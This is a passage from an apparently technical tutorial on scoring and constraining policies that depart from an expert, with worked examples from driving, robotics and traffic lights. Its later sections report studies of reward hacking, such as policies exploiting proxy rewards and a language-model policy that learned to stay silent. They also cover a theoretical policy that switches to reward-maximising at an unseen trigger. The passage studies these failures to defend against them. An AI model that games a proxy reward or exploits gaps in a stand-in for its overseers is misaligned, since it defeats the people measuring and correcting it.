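| Penalty | 0.29 on all 1,000 steps | 0.31 on 100 steps | 2.0 on 20 steps |
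|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 0 | 100 | 20 |
| Hinge | 0 | 3.3 | 113 |
| Squared distance | 934 | 107 | 889 |
| Exponential decay | 0 | 7.4 | 20 |

The step count ranks the policy with 100 barely noticeable deviations worst of the three. The hinge and the decay rank the policy with the 20 violent movements last, as most operators probably would. The squared distance ranks even that policy narrowly above the one that is always slightly off.

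The hinge seems to fit best where small errors are harmless and larger ones do steadily more harm. A step suits a limit that marks a real boundary, such as the edge of a lane. With any penalty, it helps to record the distance at every step as well as the count. Li and colleagues published only counts, so their tables don't show whether the distances for Model 3's 59 departures on HalfCheetah were closer to 0.31 or to 2.0.

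### Losses inside the tolerance

The guarantee for exact matching is that a policy's return falls short of the expert's by at most u per departure, where u is the most return that one departure can lose if the expert acts from then on. With a tolerance, steps that don't count as departures can also lose return.

To limit this loss, assume that value changes smoothly with the action. Let L be the most return that a deviation can cost per unit of distance, again with the expert acting afterwards. A step inside the tolerance then costs at most L√τ, and over an episode of at most T steps

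$$J(\pi^E)-J(\pi)\;\le\;u\cdot\mathbb{E}[\text{departures}]+L\sqrt{\tau}\,T$$

The same reasoning applies to the value that the reward leaves out, so the guaranteed minimum from the score drops by L√τT, with L now measured in that missing value. This reduction is the same for every policy, so it doesn't affect which one has the highest guaranteed minimum, but it can be large. If a deviation of 0.3 reduces that value by at most 0.5 units, a policy could lose 500 units over 1,000 steps with no counted departures. Model 3's total penalty for its 59 counted departures is about the same, at 59 × 8.5, or 502 units.

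Multiplying L by the recorded distances gives a tighter limit. In this example, a policy that is typically 0.05 away from the expert could then lose at most about 83 units. But smoothness is a strong assumption for legged robots. A slightly different command can determine whether a foot clears the ground or catches on it, and near such a point L may be so large that the limit is useless.

Small deviations can also add up even if none is large enough to count as a departure. Suppose an expert driver corrects gently, steering back by 0.1 units for each metre the car is off its line. The policy does the same but always adds 0.29 units to the left. The car drifts left until the correction cancels this bias, 2.9 metres from the line, and then drives straight on, quite possibly in the next lane. At every step the policy is within 0.3 of what the expert would do from the same position, so the count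 of departures is zero. The formula above still holds, but L is large here because an expert who corrects slowly takes a long time to undo each deviation.

### Several acceptable actions

A state can have more than one good action. For example, a driver who finds a fallen scooter in the lane can brake behind it or steer around it. If the expert steers, a policy that brakes gets a penalty for a good decision. Widening the tolerance around the expert's action is a poor solution, because a tolerance wide enough to include both braking and steering also includes driving into the scooter.

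Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, deals with this by using several references. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes 4,021 recorded driving situations of a kind that makes up less than 0.03% of ordinary driving, and a measure called the Rater Feedback Score. The driving model predicts the car's path over the next five seconds, and the score compares this path with three paths that human raters have marked from 0 to 10.

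Another model generates up to 64 candidate paths for the moment when the driver has to decide. After automatic filtering, a rater usually sees fewer than 12 and picks three, including at least one that is appropriate. Each of the three starts with 10 points. The rater deducts 2 for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficiency, and may deduct more when several problems occur together. The best of the three never scores below 6, the minimum for a path to count as safe and feasible.

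Each path has a rectangular "trust region" around it, which serves as the tolerance. Three seconds ahead, the region extends 4 metres forwards and backwards and 1 metre to each side. At five seconds, the distances are 7.2 and 1.8 metres. These distances apply to paths that start at 11 metres per second (about 40 km/h) or faster. They are half as large for starting speeds below 1.4 metres per second, and increase linearly with speed in between.

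According to *FROST-Drive* (Dong, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the two speeds come from research on pedestrian accidents. Few pedestrians die when a car hits them at 5 km/h, and about 10% do at 40 km/h. That alone would be a reason to make the region smaller at high speed. The larger region makes more sense when measured in time. A car travelling at 11 metres per second covers its 4 metres in about 0.4 seconds, while a car at 1.4 metres per second takes 1.4 seconds to cover its 2 metres, so the faster car still has less time for error.

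Let x be the larger of two ratios, the lengthwise error divided by the lengthwise limit and the sideways error divided by the sideways limit. A reference path with mark s then contributes

$$s\times 0.1^{\max(x-1,\,0)}$$

A prediction inside the region gets the full score, and outside it the score decays exponentially. The final score is the average of two numbers, the best score among the three references at each of the two times, with a minimum of 4.

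For example, a car approaches the scooter at 6.2 metres per second, a speed at which the limits are three quarters of their full size. The raters gave 9 to steering around it, 8 to braking and 3 to driving on. The model brakes a little too hard, so its path is 3.6 metres short of the braking reference after three seconds, where the limit is 3 metres, and 4 metres short after five seconds, where the limit is 5.4 metres. At three seconds x is 1.2 and the score is 8 × 0.1^0.2, or 5.0. At five seconds the prediction is inside the region and gets the full 8. The final score is 6.5, with nothing deducted for braking instead of steering.

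In one example from Xu and colleagues, the references were staying in the lane and changing lanes, and a model predicted a fast path between them. That path got the minimum score of 4. Compared with the average of the two references, it would have looked close to ideal.

The online score can use the same idea. If the engineer names every phase she would accept, or the robot's expert supplies several commands a₁, a₂ and so on, a departure is a step at which the policy is outside the tolerance of all of them:

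$$\mathbf{1}\left\{\min_k\left\|\pi(s_t)-a_k\right\|^2>\tau\right\}$$

This takes more of the expert's time, and three references may still be too few. Keskar, Trivedi and Greer (2025) object in *MTR-VP* that three paths don't cover the range of decisions open to a car. A good path that no rater selected gets the same 4 as a path into a crowd. A path that exactly follows a reference marked 1 also gets a 4, unless a better reference is close by. A prediction that starts from a 10 drops to the floor of 4 when its error exceeds the limit by about 40% at both times.

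Another weakness is that the regions are symmetrical. A path 4 metres ahead of the braking reference at five seconds would earn the full 8 for that time, even if the scooter were only 3 metres ahead of the reference.

Some evidence suggests that the score measures driving quality. When Xu and colleagues improved a model in three stages, by training it on rare situations, adding cameras and letting it generate several predictions, its score rose from 7.14 to 7.22, then 7.30, then 7.39. Among 19 systems submitted to Waymo's public ranking, they found only a mild relationship between this score and the average distance from the path the car actually took. The two measures therefore differ, but this doesn't show which is better.

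A result from Keskar and colleagues suggests that the measure may not be very sensitive. Their model scored 7.343 with camera images and 7.341 with blank ones, and they conclude that it makes no real use of the images. But the blank-image score is also surprisingly close to the 7.53 scored by Waymo's own baseline and the 7.99 scored by the best system that Xu and colleagues discuss. This is probably because Waymo's raters had to choose a moment when the car had already begun to react. The car's recent motion then reveals the start of the braking or swerve, and a model can score well by continuing it.

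A measure with a flat region is also awkward to train on, because its gradient is zero there and gives the model no direction to move in. Dong and colleagues therefore train on x itself, averaged over all points of the path. Their loss weights errors using Waymo's limits but also penalises errors within those limits.

### Comparing probabilities

Some policies give each possible action a probability and draw one at random, as a language model does each time it produces the next piece of text. Counting mismatches with the expert's actions makes little sense for these policies, because even two copies of the same policy would often pick different actions.

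The usual alternative is the **Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence**, which compares the probabilities:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi\,\|\,\pi^{E}\right)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi^{E}(a\mid s)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two policies agree completely. If the engineer would give west–east and north–south green half the time each, and the program gives them green 90% and 10% of the time, the divergence is 0.9 log 1.8 + 0.1 log 0.2, or 0.37. If the program always chooses west–east, it rises to 0.69. It is 4.6 when the program always makes a choice that the engineer makes once in a hundred times, and infinite when she never makes that choice.

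Many policies for continuous actions sample each action from a Gaussian. If the policy's Gaussian and the expert's have the same standard deviation σ, the KL divergence between them is the squared distance between their means divided by 2σ². A KL penalty then behaves like the squared-distance penalty above, so it penalises any difference between the means, however small, and has no upper limit.

Language-model developers use KL penalties in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then train the language model to earn a high reward from it. Too much of this training produces nonsense that the reward model rates highly. Developers usually counter this by maximising the reward minus a multiple of the KL divergence from the language model as it was before reinforcement learning. That earlier model takes the place of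 the expert.

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) call this penalty the industry standard, and they kept that description when they revised the paper in March 2025. They treat a whole answer as a single action, which fits a chatbot that replies once. They expected the approach to become less adequate as developers trained models over long conversations or with tools, where one action changes what the model sees next, and by 2026 such training is common. The case for the penalty is strongest when the reward comes from a learned model of human preferences. It is weaker when a program can check the answer directly, as in much of mathematics, because the reward has less error for the policy to exploit.

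### Comparing where policies spend their time

One of the experiments by Laidlaw and colleagues is similar to the example of the car that drives 2.9 metres off its line. A policy gives insulin to simulated diabetes patients, and its reward puts too much weight on the cost of the insulin. The policy learns to give only slightly less insulin than the standard treatment, but the patients' glucose levels end up far outside the healthy range.

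Comparing actions misses this because the harm comes from the states the policy reaches. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compare **occupancy measures**. A policy's occupancy measure μ(s, a) is the share of time it spends in state s taking action a, usually with less weight on later steps. The average reward per step is then the sum, over all state-action pairs, of μ(s, a) times the reward. The drifting car's occupancy measure would clearly differ from the expert's, since the expert spends almost no time 2.9 metres to the left.

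They define reward hacking using a true reward that nobody can write down, a proxy reward that the policy optimises, and a base policy, such as a human driver or an existing treatment. The proxy is "r-correlated" if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

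One of their examples is a road on which a few driverless cars mix with human drivers. The true aim is to reduce total travel time, and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary traffic, higher average speed goes with lower total travel time. But the optimised policy makes the driverless cars block a motorway slip road, which speeds up traffic on the motorway and leaves drivers on the slip road stuck indefinitely. Human drivers hardly ever stop there indefinitely, so this failure could not be seen in the correlation observed in normal traffic.

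This suggests keeping the policy close to states and actions that the base policy visits often. Let G be the policy's gain in average true reward over the base policy, and G′ its gain in proxy reward, each divided by the standard deviation of that reward under the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

$$G\;\ge\;\frac1r\left(G'-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right),\qquad \chi^2=\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\!\left[\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_{\text{base}}(s,a)}\right]-1$$

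provided that the policy never does anything that the base policy never does. The **χ² divergence** (chi-squared) measures how much more often the policy visits certain pairs than the base policy does.

The proof splits the proxy into r times the true reward, with both rewards in standard units, and a remainder. Under the base policy, the remainder is uncorrelated with the true reward and has variance 1 − r². A new policy can raise the remainder's average only by visiting different pairs, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the rise to √(1 − r²) times √χ². Any proxy gain beyond this limit must come from the true reward.

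If the correlation r is 0.8, √(1 − r²) is 0.6. A policy that gains 0.4 in proxy reward with a χ² of 0.25 is then guaranteed a true gain of at least (0.4 − 0.3)/0.8, or about 0.13. If the same proxy gain requires a χ² of 1, the lower bound is (0.4 − 0.6)/0.8, or −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen. Laidlaw and colleagues also show that in some environments a better policy exists but no policy has a positive lower bound.

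They prefer χ² to KL because it rises more sharply when a policy visits situations that are rare under the base policy. Suppose a policy spends 20% of its time in a situation where the base policy spends 1%. The KL divergence is about 0.43 and χ² is 3.6. If the base policy spends only 0.1% of its time there, KL roughly doubles to 0.88, while χ² rises to about 40.

They tested these penalties in four realistic environments and a small grid world. In the pandemic simulation, the policy sets lockdown rules and the proxy leaves out their political cost. For the language model, a small reward model is the proxy and a larger one stands in for the true reward. Nobody can calculate the occupancy measures directly in tasks this large, so the researchers trained a network to distinguish the two policies' states and actions and used its output to estimate the divergence. The table gives the median true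 reward over five training runs, where higher is better.

| Environment | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL on actions | χ² on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |

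Without a penalty, every policy does much worse than the base policy. The glucose results show the clearest benefit from comparing occupancy. A KL penalty on the doses leaves patients no better off than the standard treatment, whereas the occupancy penalty achieves about 86% of the improvement from training on the true reward. In the pandemic simulation, the occupancy penalty achieves only 11%. For the language model, comparing occupancy is equivalent to comparing actions, so the results compare only χ² with KL. The difference of 0.13 is smaller than the variation between training runs with KL.

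The advantage also depends on which occupancy is compared and how the penalty strength is chosen. The table uses occupancy of states and actions together. When Laidlaw and colleagues compared states alone, χ² scored −2.18 in traffic, far behind the KL penalty on actions, and in the pandemic simulation KL did better than χ². They also report each method at its best penalty strength, which they found by measuring the true reward. A builder who lacks the true reward can't do that, although the occupancy penalties worked over a wider range of strengths.

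For almost any penalty based on differences between action probabilities, their appendix gives an environment in which a policy improves its penalised reward while its true reward falls below the base policy's. This doesn't contradict the online score's guarantee, which requires an exchange rate of at least u, because u depends on the environment. No single exchange rate works in every environment, but a builder who knows how much damage one departure can do in a particular task can set one that works there.

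Replacing the count of departures with an occupancy penalty would require recordings of the expert in control, since an expert who only comments on the policy's states never shows which states they would have reached themselves. It would also penalise improvements, because a program that keeps queues shorter than the engineer ever did spends its time in states that are rare or absent in her records. For a live system, it may be enough to keep the count and also compare how a few quantities are distributed under the policy and under the expert. The builder can choose quantities that should stay in their usual range, such as the longest wait on the side street or the car's distance from its line.

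## Checking the expert whose behaviour sets the standard

All the measures of departure so far treat the expert's action as the right one. When a policy acts differently, the online score subtracts the same amount whether the policy's action is a mistake, one of several good actions in that state, or better than the expert's.

The performance difference lemma helps to tell these cases apart. With the same Q^E_t, in which the expert makes every later decision, the gain from a departure is

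$$g_t(s)=Q^E_t(s,\pi(s))-Q^E_t(s,\pi^E(s))$$

A mistake has a negative gain, an equally good alternative has a gain near zero, and an improvement has a positive gain. By the lemma, the expected gains add up to the difference between the policy's return and the expert's. The expert never departs from itself, so its score, in units of return, equals its return. A policy can therefore outscore the expert only if its departures gain more than the exchange rate c on average.

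Suppose the engineer at the junction tends to leave a light green for a few seconds after the queue has cleared. Program A copies this habit, while Program B switches the light as soon as the queue is gone. The penalty for one departure is 1.5 units.

| | Return | Departures | Return − 1.5 × departures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 900 | 0 | 900 |
| Program A | 880 | 10 | 865 |
| Program B | 930 | 60 | 840 |

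Program B's departures gain half a unit each, and nobody on the side street waits any longer because of them. B still scores below A, even though A's task return is 50 units lower. B would score higher only if the penalty were below (930 − 880)/(60 − 10), or 1 unit per departure.

The formula scores improvements even worse when the reward doesn't measure them, because no gain in return offsets the penalty. If the engineer neglects the side street and a program serves it at 40 extra steps without changing the return, the program's score falls by 60.

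Penalties cause the same trouble in training. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations under Soft Expert Guidance* (2019), a penalty for differing from imperfect demonstrations can lead training to a suboptimal policy. Limiting the difference instead can avoid this, because a wide enough limit always includes the best policy. But the builder would have to know how wide to set the limit, which is hard before anyone has found that policy.

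### How good are people's corrections?

The human study in *Q-OIL* gives some idea of how often a human expert improves on a robot. Eight participants, all experienced in controlling robots remotely, each supervised a robot as it learned three simulated tasks, Lift, Can and Square. A person was in control for about 40,000 of the roughly 200,000 steps in the 24 runs.

To judge the corrections, the researchers trained a separate reference policy for each task, along with an estimate Q* of the value of each action. The only reward was for completing the task, so an action that leads to success in n steps is worth about γⁿ, where γ is the discount factor. Comparing two values therefore means comparing how long the robot would take to finish.

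The human's action had a higher estimated value than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, depending on the participant. After a correcting action, the robot needed on average 3.16 times the optimal number of steps to finish, compared with 1.91 times after an action from a separate human demonstration. About 30% of the stretches under human control left the robot further from success than at the start.

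Some corrections were just a different way of doing the task. The trained robots eventually chose different actions from the ones their supervisors had shown them, although both succeeded about 70% to 80% of the time. The researchers suggest that the robots and supervisors had settled on different solutions, such as gripping an object from the left or from the right.

Before the participants took over, the robot's progress over the preceding steps had stalled or reversed. They weren't responding to single bad actions, because the robot's latest action was about as good just before a takeover as at other times. A model based on stalled progress identified 61% of the interventions in data it hadn't seen, compared with 45% for a model based on single bad actions. But only 17.5% of the interventions predicted by the stalled-progress model were real, so much of the timing remains unexplained.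 Counting disagreements at single steps may therefore miss what worries a supervisor.

The range of 51.8% to 69.9% measures how often people were right, but not how much it mattered. A person who catches every serious mistake and otherwise picks between nearly equal actions could still score close to 50%. Q*, the estimate of value, may also undervalue people's choices, because it comes from a network trained alongside one policy and may underrate a grip that this policy rarely tried. And the participants chose when to step in, whereas the online score requires a judgement at every step. The figures therefore don't establish what share of departures in a live system are false alarms, but they are a good reason not to assume that it is zero.

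Driving records are similarly limited, since they contain only the path the driver took. In *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration*, Rao, Tang and colleagues (2026) searched for alternatives in simulation and kept about 27 acceptable paths per scene, although some differed by only 25 centimetres on average.

### How much does a weaker expert matter?

That depends on whether anything else in the system can correct the expert. Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms*, tested this with BRACE, a system that helps a person steer a cursor or a robot arm. It combines the user's input with the action of an expert policy, which is a program:

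$$\text{executed action}=(1-b)\times\text{user's action}+b\times\text{expert's action}$$

A trained network sets b at each moment, keeping it low while the user's target is unclear and raising it near obstacles. Farhadi and colleagues weakened the expert in several ways and measured success with and without the rest of the system.

| Expert policy | Success of the expert alone | Success with BRACE |
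|---|---|---|
| Full strength | 100% | 98.2% |
| Shorter planning horizon | 82.4% | 94.1% |
| Delayed reactions | 73.6% | 92.8% |
| Random errors | 63.1% | 90.5% |

The expert's success fell by 37 percentage points, while success with BRACE fell by 8. Farhadi and colleagues conclude that the system adapts to the user instead of copying the expert, but warn that it can't make up for a fundamentally flawed expert.

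The online score uses no other information that could correct the expert's mistakes. If the engineer reacts ten seconds late, a program that reacts on time is counted as departing from expert behaviour whenever the delay matters. Habitual errors do more harm than random ones because they favour the policies that share them, while random errors affect all candidate policies about equally.

### Stepping in only when value is lost

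Xue, Peng and colleagues (2023) address this problem in training in *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations*. A teacher policy watches a student policy and takes over when necessary. In many earlier systems, the teacher takes over whenever the student acts differently from how the teacher would. Xue and colleagues give the example of a cautious teacher that always stays behind a slow car. It takes over each time the student tries to overtake, so the student never completes the manoeuvre.

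Under their rule, the teacher takes over only if

$$V^{T}(s)-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[Q^{T}(s,a)\right]>\varepsilon$$

V^T(s) is the expected return if the teacher acts from state s onwards, and Q^T(s, a) is the expected return if the first action is a and the teacher acts afterwards. The left-hand side is the loss from letting the student choose one action, which is the gain g with its sign reversed. If overtaking leads to a higher return, the loss is negative and the student may overtake.

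They prove that the shared return falls short of the teacher's by at most (1 − β)ε/(1 − γ), where β is the rate of intervention, weighted by how far the two policies differ. With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.1 and β = 0.2, the maximum shortfall is 8 units. For the rule based on differences in action, they derive both a lower and an upper limit on the shared return, so a weak teacher also limits how good the shared behaviour can be.

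In practice, several networks trained on the teacher's driving estimate the values. The teacher also takes over when their estimates differ widely, because that suggests the situation is unfamiliar.

Xue and colleagues tested the method in a driving simulator with teachers of high, medium and low skill. The students reached a similar return with all three teachers within 200,000 steps and outperformed the weaker teachers. Students trained with two earlier methods, including one based on differences in action, did much worse with the medium and low teachers. The new method also led to fewer crashes and lane departures during training. However, the action-based method performed best on one of three simpler control tasks.

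If the online score used the same rule and counted a departure only when it lost more than ε, it would count the same loss twice, because the rule calculates value from the reward and the score's first sum already includes any lost reward. It would also leave out a departure that kept the side street waiting without reducing the return. Xue and colleagues can subtract a safety cost from the reward, but only if someone measures that cost. For the online score, the estimated gain is more useful for deciding which departures a person should review.

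### Replacing the person with a model

Because a person's answers are expensive, a builder may train a model to predict them from records and compare the policy with that model. The KL penalty for language models often works this way, since it penalizes the policy for departing from an earlier model that learned by predicting human text.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) that a model standing in for the expert becomes unreliable in new situations. Training leads the model to assign high probability to what the expert does, but it does much less to make the model assign low probability to what the expert would never do.

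Suppose the engineer would never switch the lights off, but the model gives this a probability of 1% because the records don't exclude it. Suppose also that the queue sensors report an empty junction when the lights are off, so switching them off mistakenly earns a high reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) show in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that the best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each of the model's probabilities by the exponential of the reward (divided by the strength of the penalty), then rescales them to add up to 1. If switching off earns 7 units more than any other action and the strength is 1, its probability rises from 1% to 92%. The probability would stay at zero if the reference were the engineer herself instead of the model.

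Cohen and colleagues also prove a more general result for an ideal learner that considers every computable explanation of the records and gives simpler ones more weight. One explanation is that the engineer will carry on as before. Another is that she will do so until the first snowfall and then do whatever earns the most reward. If it has never snowed, both explanations fit the records equally well, so the learner can prefer the first only because it is simpler.

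If describing the second explanation takes 20 extra bits, the learner gives it at least 2⁻²⁰ (about one millionth) times the weight of the first. A policy that switches to maximising reward at the first snowfall then has a total KL divergence from the learner of at most 20 bits, or 13.9 nats (using natural logarithms). This limit doesn't grow however long the policy continues, because once the behaviour has begun, the learner quickly assigns it high probability.

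More records help very little, because they rule out surprises that depend on events already recorded, but other simple events are still to come. Cohen and colleagues prove that, as records accumulate, the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit.

No computer can run this ideal learner, so the experiment tested part of the argument on a language model, Mixtral. A policy played a teacher in a written conversation, and the original model played the student. The reward was higher when the student's replies sounded more positive. The policy's total KL divergence from the original model was limited to 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

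The policies learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5, so a silent conversation brought a steady reward. Most of the KL divergence came in the first few turns, and continuing the silence then added very little. When another language model compared the conversations, it preferred the original model's teaching in 89% of comparisons with the 20-nat policies and 85% of those with the 10-nat policies.

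Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations (about e¹⁰, corresponding to 10 nats) has a teacher who keeps answering with silence. If they are right, the policies were much further from real teachers than from the model of them, but they didn't measure this. They also left out one of the four 10-nat runs because it had earned too little reward, and they note that the experiment doesn't test whether policies with very high reward tend to be simple. A silent teacher is also merely unhelpful, which is much less serious than the disasters that motivate the theory.

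Other evidence is more favourable to KL penalties. In the language-model experiment by Laidlaw and colleagues, the penalty turned a large loss of true reward into a small gain, although they needed the true reward to find the right penalty strength.

A builder who only scores finished policies faces less risk, because those policies never trained against the stand-in and can't have learned to exploit its gaps. Choosing the highest-scoring of five policies exploits those gaps only slightly, while retraining a policy to raise its score could exploit them a great deal. But even a finished policy may share the stand-in's mistakes if both learned from the same records, and the score will count those mistakes as agreement.

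Cohen and colleagues propose a stand-in that asks for help. It keeps a set of plausible models of the expert and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If one model gives 70% to west–east green and 30% to north–south green, and another gives 50% to each, the stand-in uses 50% and 30%. It asks the engineer with the remaining 20% probability. As long as the set includes a correct model of her, the stand-in gives zero probability to any action she would never take.

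Nobody yet knows how to compute this version efficiently, and Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend a small group of models as a substitute where mistakes could be catastrophic. A small group may be good enough for scoring a traffic program. The builder can accept the models' answer where they agree, and ask the engineer about the states where they disagree and a random sample of the rest, in case the models make the same mistake.

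### Three checks on the expert

The first check is to ask the expert the same questions twice. The engineer labels 200 recorded states and then labels them again a few weeks later in a different order. Suppose there are two plausible phases in each state and she changes her answer in 8% of the states. If she is equally inconsistent everywhere, about 4% of her answers differ from her usual choice. A policy that always made her usual choice would then have about 42 departures in 1,000 steps. More generally, if e is this error rate and D is the true number of departures in T steps, the expected count is

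$$eT+(1-2e)D$$

This kind of inconsistency raises low counts without changing their order, although it can change the ranking if the engineer is inconsistent mainly in states that only some policies reach.

Next, a second engineer labels the same states. The raw agreement rate can be misleading, because two people who each keep the current phase 90% of the time would agree in 82% of states by chance. If they actually agree in 90%, that is only 8 of the 18 percentage points available beyond chance.

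The builder can also score the second engineer as if she were a policy. If she departs from her colleague on 10% of steps, a program that departs on 9% is within the normal range for engineers. The builder can also rank the programs again with her answers as the standard, to see whether the first ranking depended on one person's habits. Where the engineers choose differently and both have good reasons, the builder can leave both actions unpenalized.

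The last check is to review a sample of departures by their outcomes. In a simulator, the builder can return to the state where a departure occurred and run the simulation twice from there, once with the policy's action and once with the expert's, leaving the expert in control afterwards. The average difference over many runs estimates the gain g, and the builder can also record the longest wait on the side street in those runs. At a real junction only one of the two actions is taken, so reviewers have to judge what would have followed the other. They should do this without knowing which action came from the policy.

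The departures from each policy have to be sampled separately. Suppose a review found that 20% of Model 2's 131 departures on HalfCheetah were mistakes, and 60% of Model 3's 59 departures. Model 2 would then have about 26 mistakes and Model 3 about 35. Since Model 2 also has the higher return, it would be better whatever the penalty per mistake. A sample of 100 departures from each policy would be enough to tell 20% from 60%, because the margin of error is at most about 10 percentage points.

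### Is a familiar standard safer?

An expert who fails some of these checks may still be a better guide than the reward alone. People who have worked with the engineer for years know her habits, and the drivers have adjusted to them, whereas faults in a reward may stay hidden until a policy exploits them. In the experiments by Laidlaw and colleagues, the existing policy was often mediocre, but staying close to it still prevented the worst outcomes.

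This is a good argument for a high penalty per departure when a policy first goes live. It gets weaker when the policy reaches states that the engineer has never handled, because her answers there are as untested as the policy's. A high penalty can also preserve a fault that nobody notices because it is familiar, such as overly long waits for drivers on the side street.

The expert's performance can also serve as a minimum instead of a target. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes a cautious agent that, in the limit, performs at least as well as its mentor while asking for help less and less. Cohen and Hutter expect it to do somewhat better than a human mentor, but they give only informal arguments for this.

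The online score becomes more lenient only if the builder adjusts it. At the junction, if repeated reviews show that switching as soon as the queue clears does no harm, the engineer can add that action to the ones she accepts. Program B would then keep its higher return and no longer be penalised for those 60 departures.

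## Penalising, limiting or overriding: soft and hard constraints in continuous control

If a single command can break a robot's leg, a penalty applied afterwards cannot prevent the damage. A builder may therefore want a hard limit on how far the policy can depart from expert behaviour, or a system that replaces some actions before the robot carries them out.

Li and colleagues call the penalty term in their score a constraint, which is "hard" when the policy has to match the expert exactly and "soft" when it only has to stay within the tolerance. Safe reinforcement learning uses the two words differently, to describe how strictly a limit holds. A **hard constraint** must hold at every step, while a **soft constraint** may be broken in exchange for a penalty or has to hold only on average. By that usage, both versions of Li and colleagues' penalty are soft, because a policy can depart from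 the expert any number of times if its return is high enough to make up for it.

### One joint, three treatments

Suppose the expert would send 0.2 to the robot's knee, the policy sends 0.8, and the tolerance is 0.3.

| Treatment | Command carried out | What the builder records |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty | 0.8 | One departure, which subtracts 8.5 units of return on HalfCheetah |
| Projection | 0.5 | One correction |
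| Override | 0.2 | One correction |

**Projection** replaces the policy's action with the nearest action inside the tolerance. With several joints, it moves the action in a straight line towards the expert's until the distance is √τ:

$$a=\pi^E(s)+\min\left(1,\frac{\sqrt\tau}{\|\pi(s)-\pi^E(s)\|}\right)\left(\pi(s)-\pi^E(s)\right)$$

Here the ratio is 0.3/0.6, so the knee gets a command halfway between the two. An **override** discards the policy's action and carries out the expert's. Li and colleagues' retraining method uses one whenever the policy's action is outside the tolerance.

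Projection avoids sudden jumps. If the policy's command rises from 0.49 to 0.51, projection carries out 0.49 and then 0.50, while an override switches from 0.49 to 0.20, which could unbalance a running robot. But projection can produce a bad compromise. Suppose that when the driver finds a fallen scooter in the lane, the expert steers left at −0.5 and the policy steers right at 0.5. Either action would miss the scooter, but projection steers left at only −0.2, which may not. At the junction, no phase is halfway between two others, so the engineer can only override.

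Both treatments improve the guarantee on return. Since no action outside the tolerance takes effect, the loss of up to u per departure disappears, leaving only the possible loss inside the tolerance, L√τT. Neither treatment helps with the car that drifts 2.9 metres off its line, because none of its actions is far enough from the expert's to trigger a correction.

When the expert corrects a robot's actions before it executes them, the executed actions contain no departures, so a score based on them would equal the weighted return and hide how often the policy needed help. The builder should also log the policy's proposed actions and present the result as the joint performance of the policy and the expert.

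The expert also has to choose an action before the robot moves, so on HalfCheetah it has to be a program. A builder with a program good enough to override the policy could let that program control the robot by itself. Adding the policy is worthwhile only if its actions within the tolerance yield a higher task return than the expert's.

### Limiting the number of departures

An operator who can't put a price on a departure may still know how many are acceptable. The standard way to express this is a **constrained Markov decision process**. It has states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards like any reinforcement-learning problem, plus a cost for each step that is never negative. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, state the aim as

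$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}[\text{return}]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}[\text{total cost}]\le\kappa$$

where κ is the limit. If each departure has a cost of 1, the total cost is the number of departures.

A limit can select a policy that no price would. Add an invented Model 6 to the HalfCheetah results, with a return of 8,450 and 100 departures:

| Policy | Return | Departures | Return − 8.5 × departures | Within a limit of 100? |
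|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 2 | 8,732 | 131 | 7,618.5 | No |
| Model 6 (invented) | 8,450 | 100 | 7,600 | Yes |
| Model 3 | 8,292 | 59 | 7,790.5 | Yes |
| Model 4 | 8,076 | 49 | 7,659.5 | Yes |

Models 1 and 5 also exceed the limit, with 559 and 104 departures. Of the three policies that meet it, Model 6 has the highest return, so the limit selects Model 6. No exchange rate would select it, because Model 6 beats Model 2 only if each departure subtracts more than 282/31, or about 9.1, units of return, and beats Model 3 only if each subtracts less than 158/41, or about 3.9.

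Whether a limit or a penalty is better depends on why the limit is 100. The limit reflects a real capacity if an operator can review only 100 departures per run and has to ignore the rest, and Model 6 makes good use of that capacity. But if the 101st departure does the same harm as the first, a penalty for each departure is more accurate and Model 6 is a poor choice.

A small change in a limit can also change which policy is selected. On Walker2d, a two-legged robot, Li and colleagues report a return of 4,106 with 328 departures for Model 2 and 3,767 with 302 for Model 4. The other three policies have at least 360 departures. A limit of 330 selects Model 2, a limit of 310 selects Model 4, whose return is 339 lower, and a limit of 300 rules out all five. The exchange rate of 4 on this task would rank all five, with Model 2 first, and Model 2 would stay first if the rate were slightly different.

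Hopper shows a worse failure. Only Model 1 stays within a limit of 100 departures, and it probably falls over at once. As with the penalty, the builder can prevent this by counting the steps lost to a fall as departures.

A policy can meet the limit and still have terrible episodes. For example, a policy with no departures in nine episodes and 1,000 in the tenth averages 100 per episode. The usual constrained problem is therefore a soft one, except when κ = 0. Costs can't be negative, so the average can be zero only if departures practically never happen.

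### A price that adjusts itself

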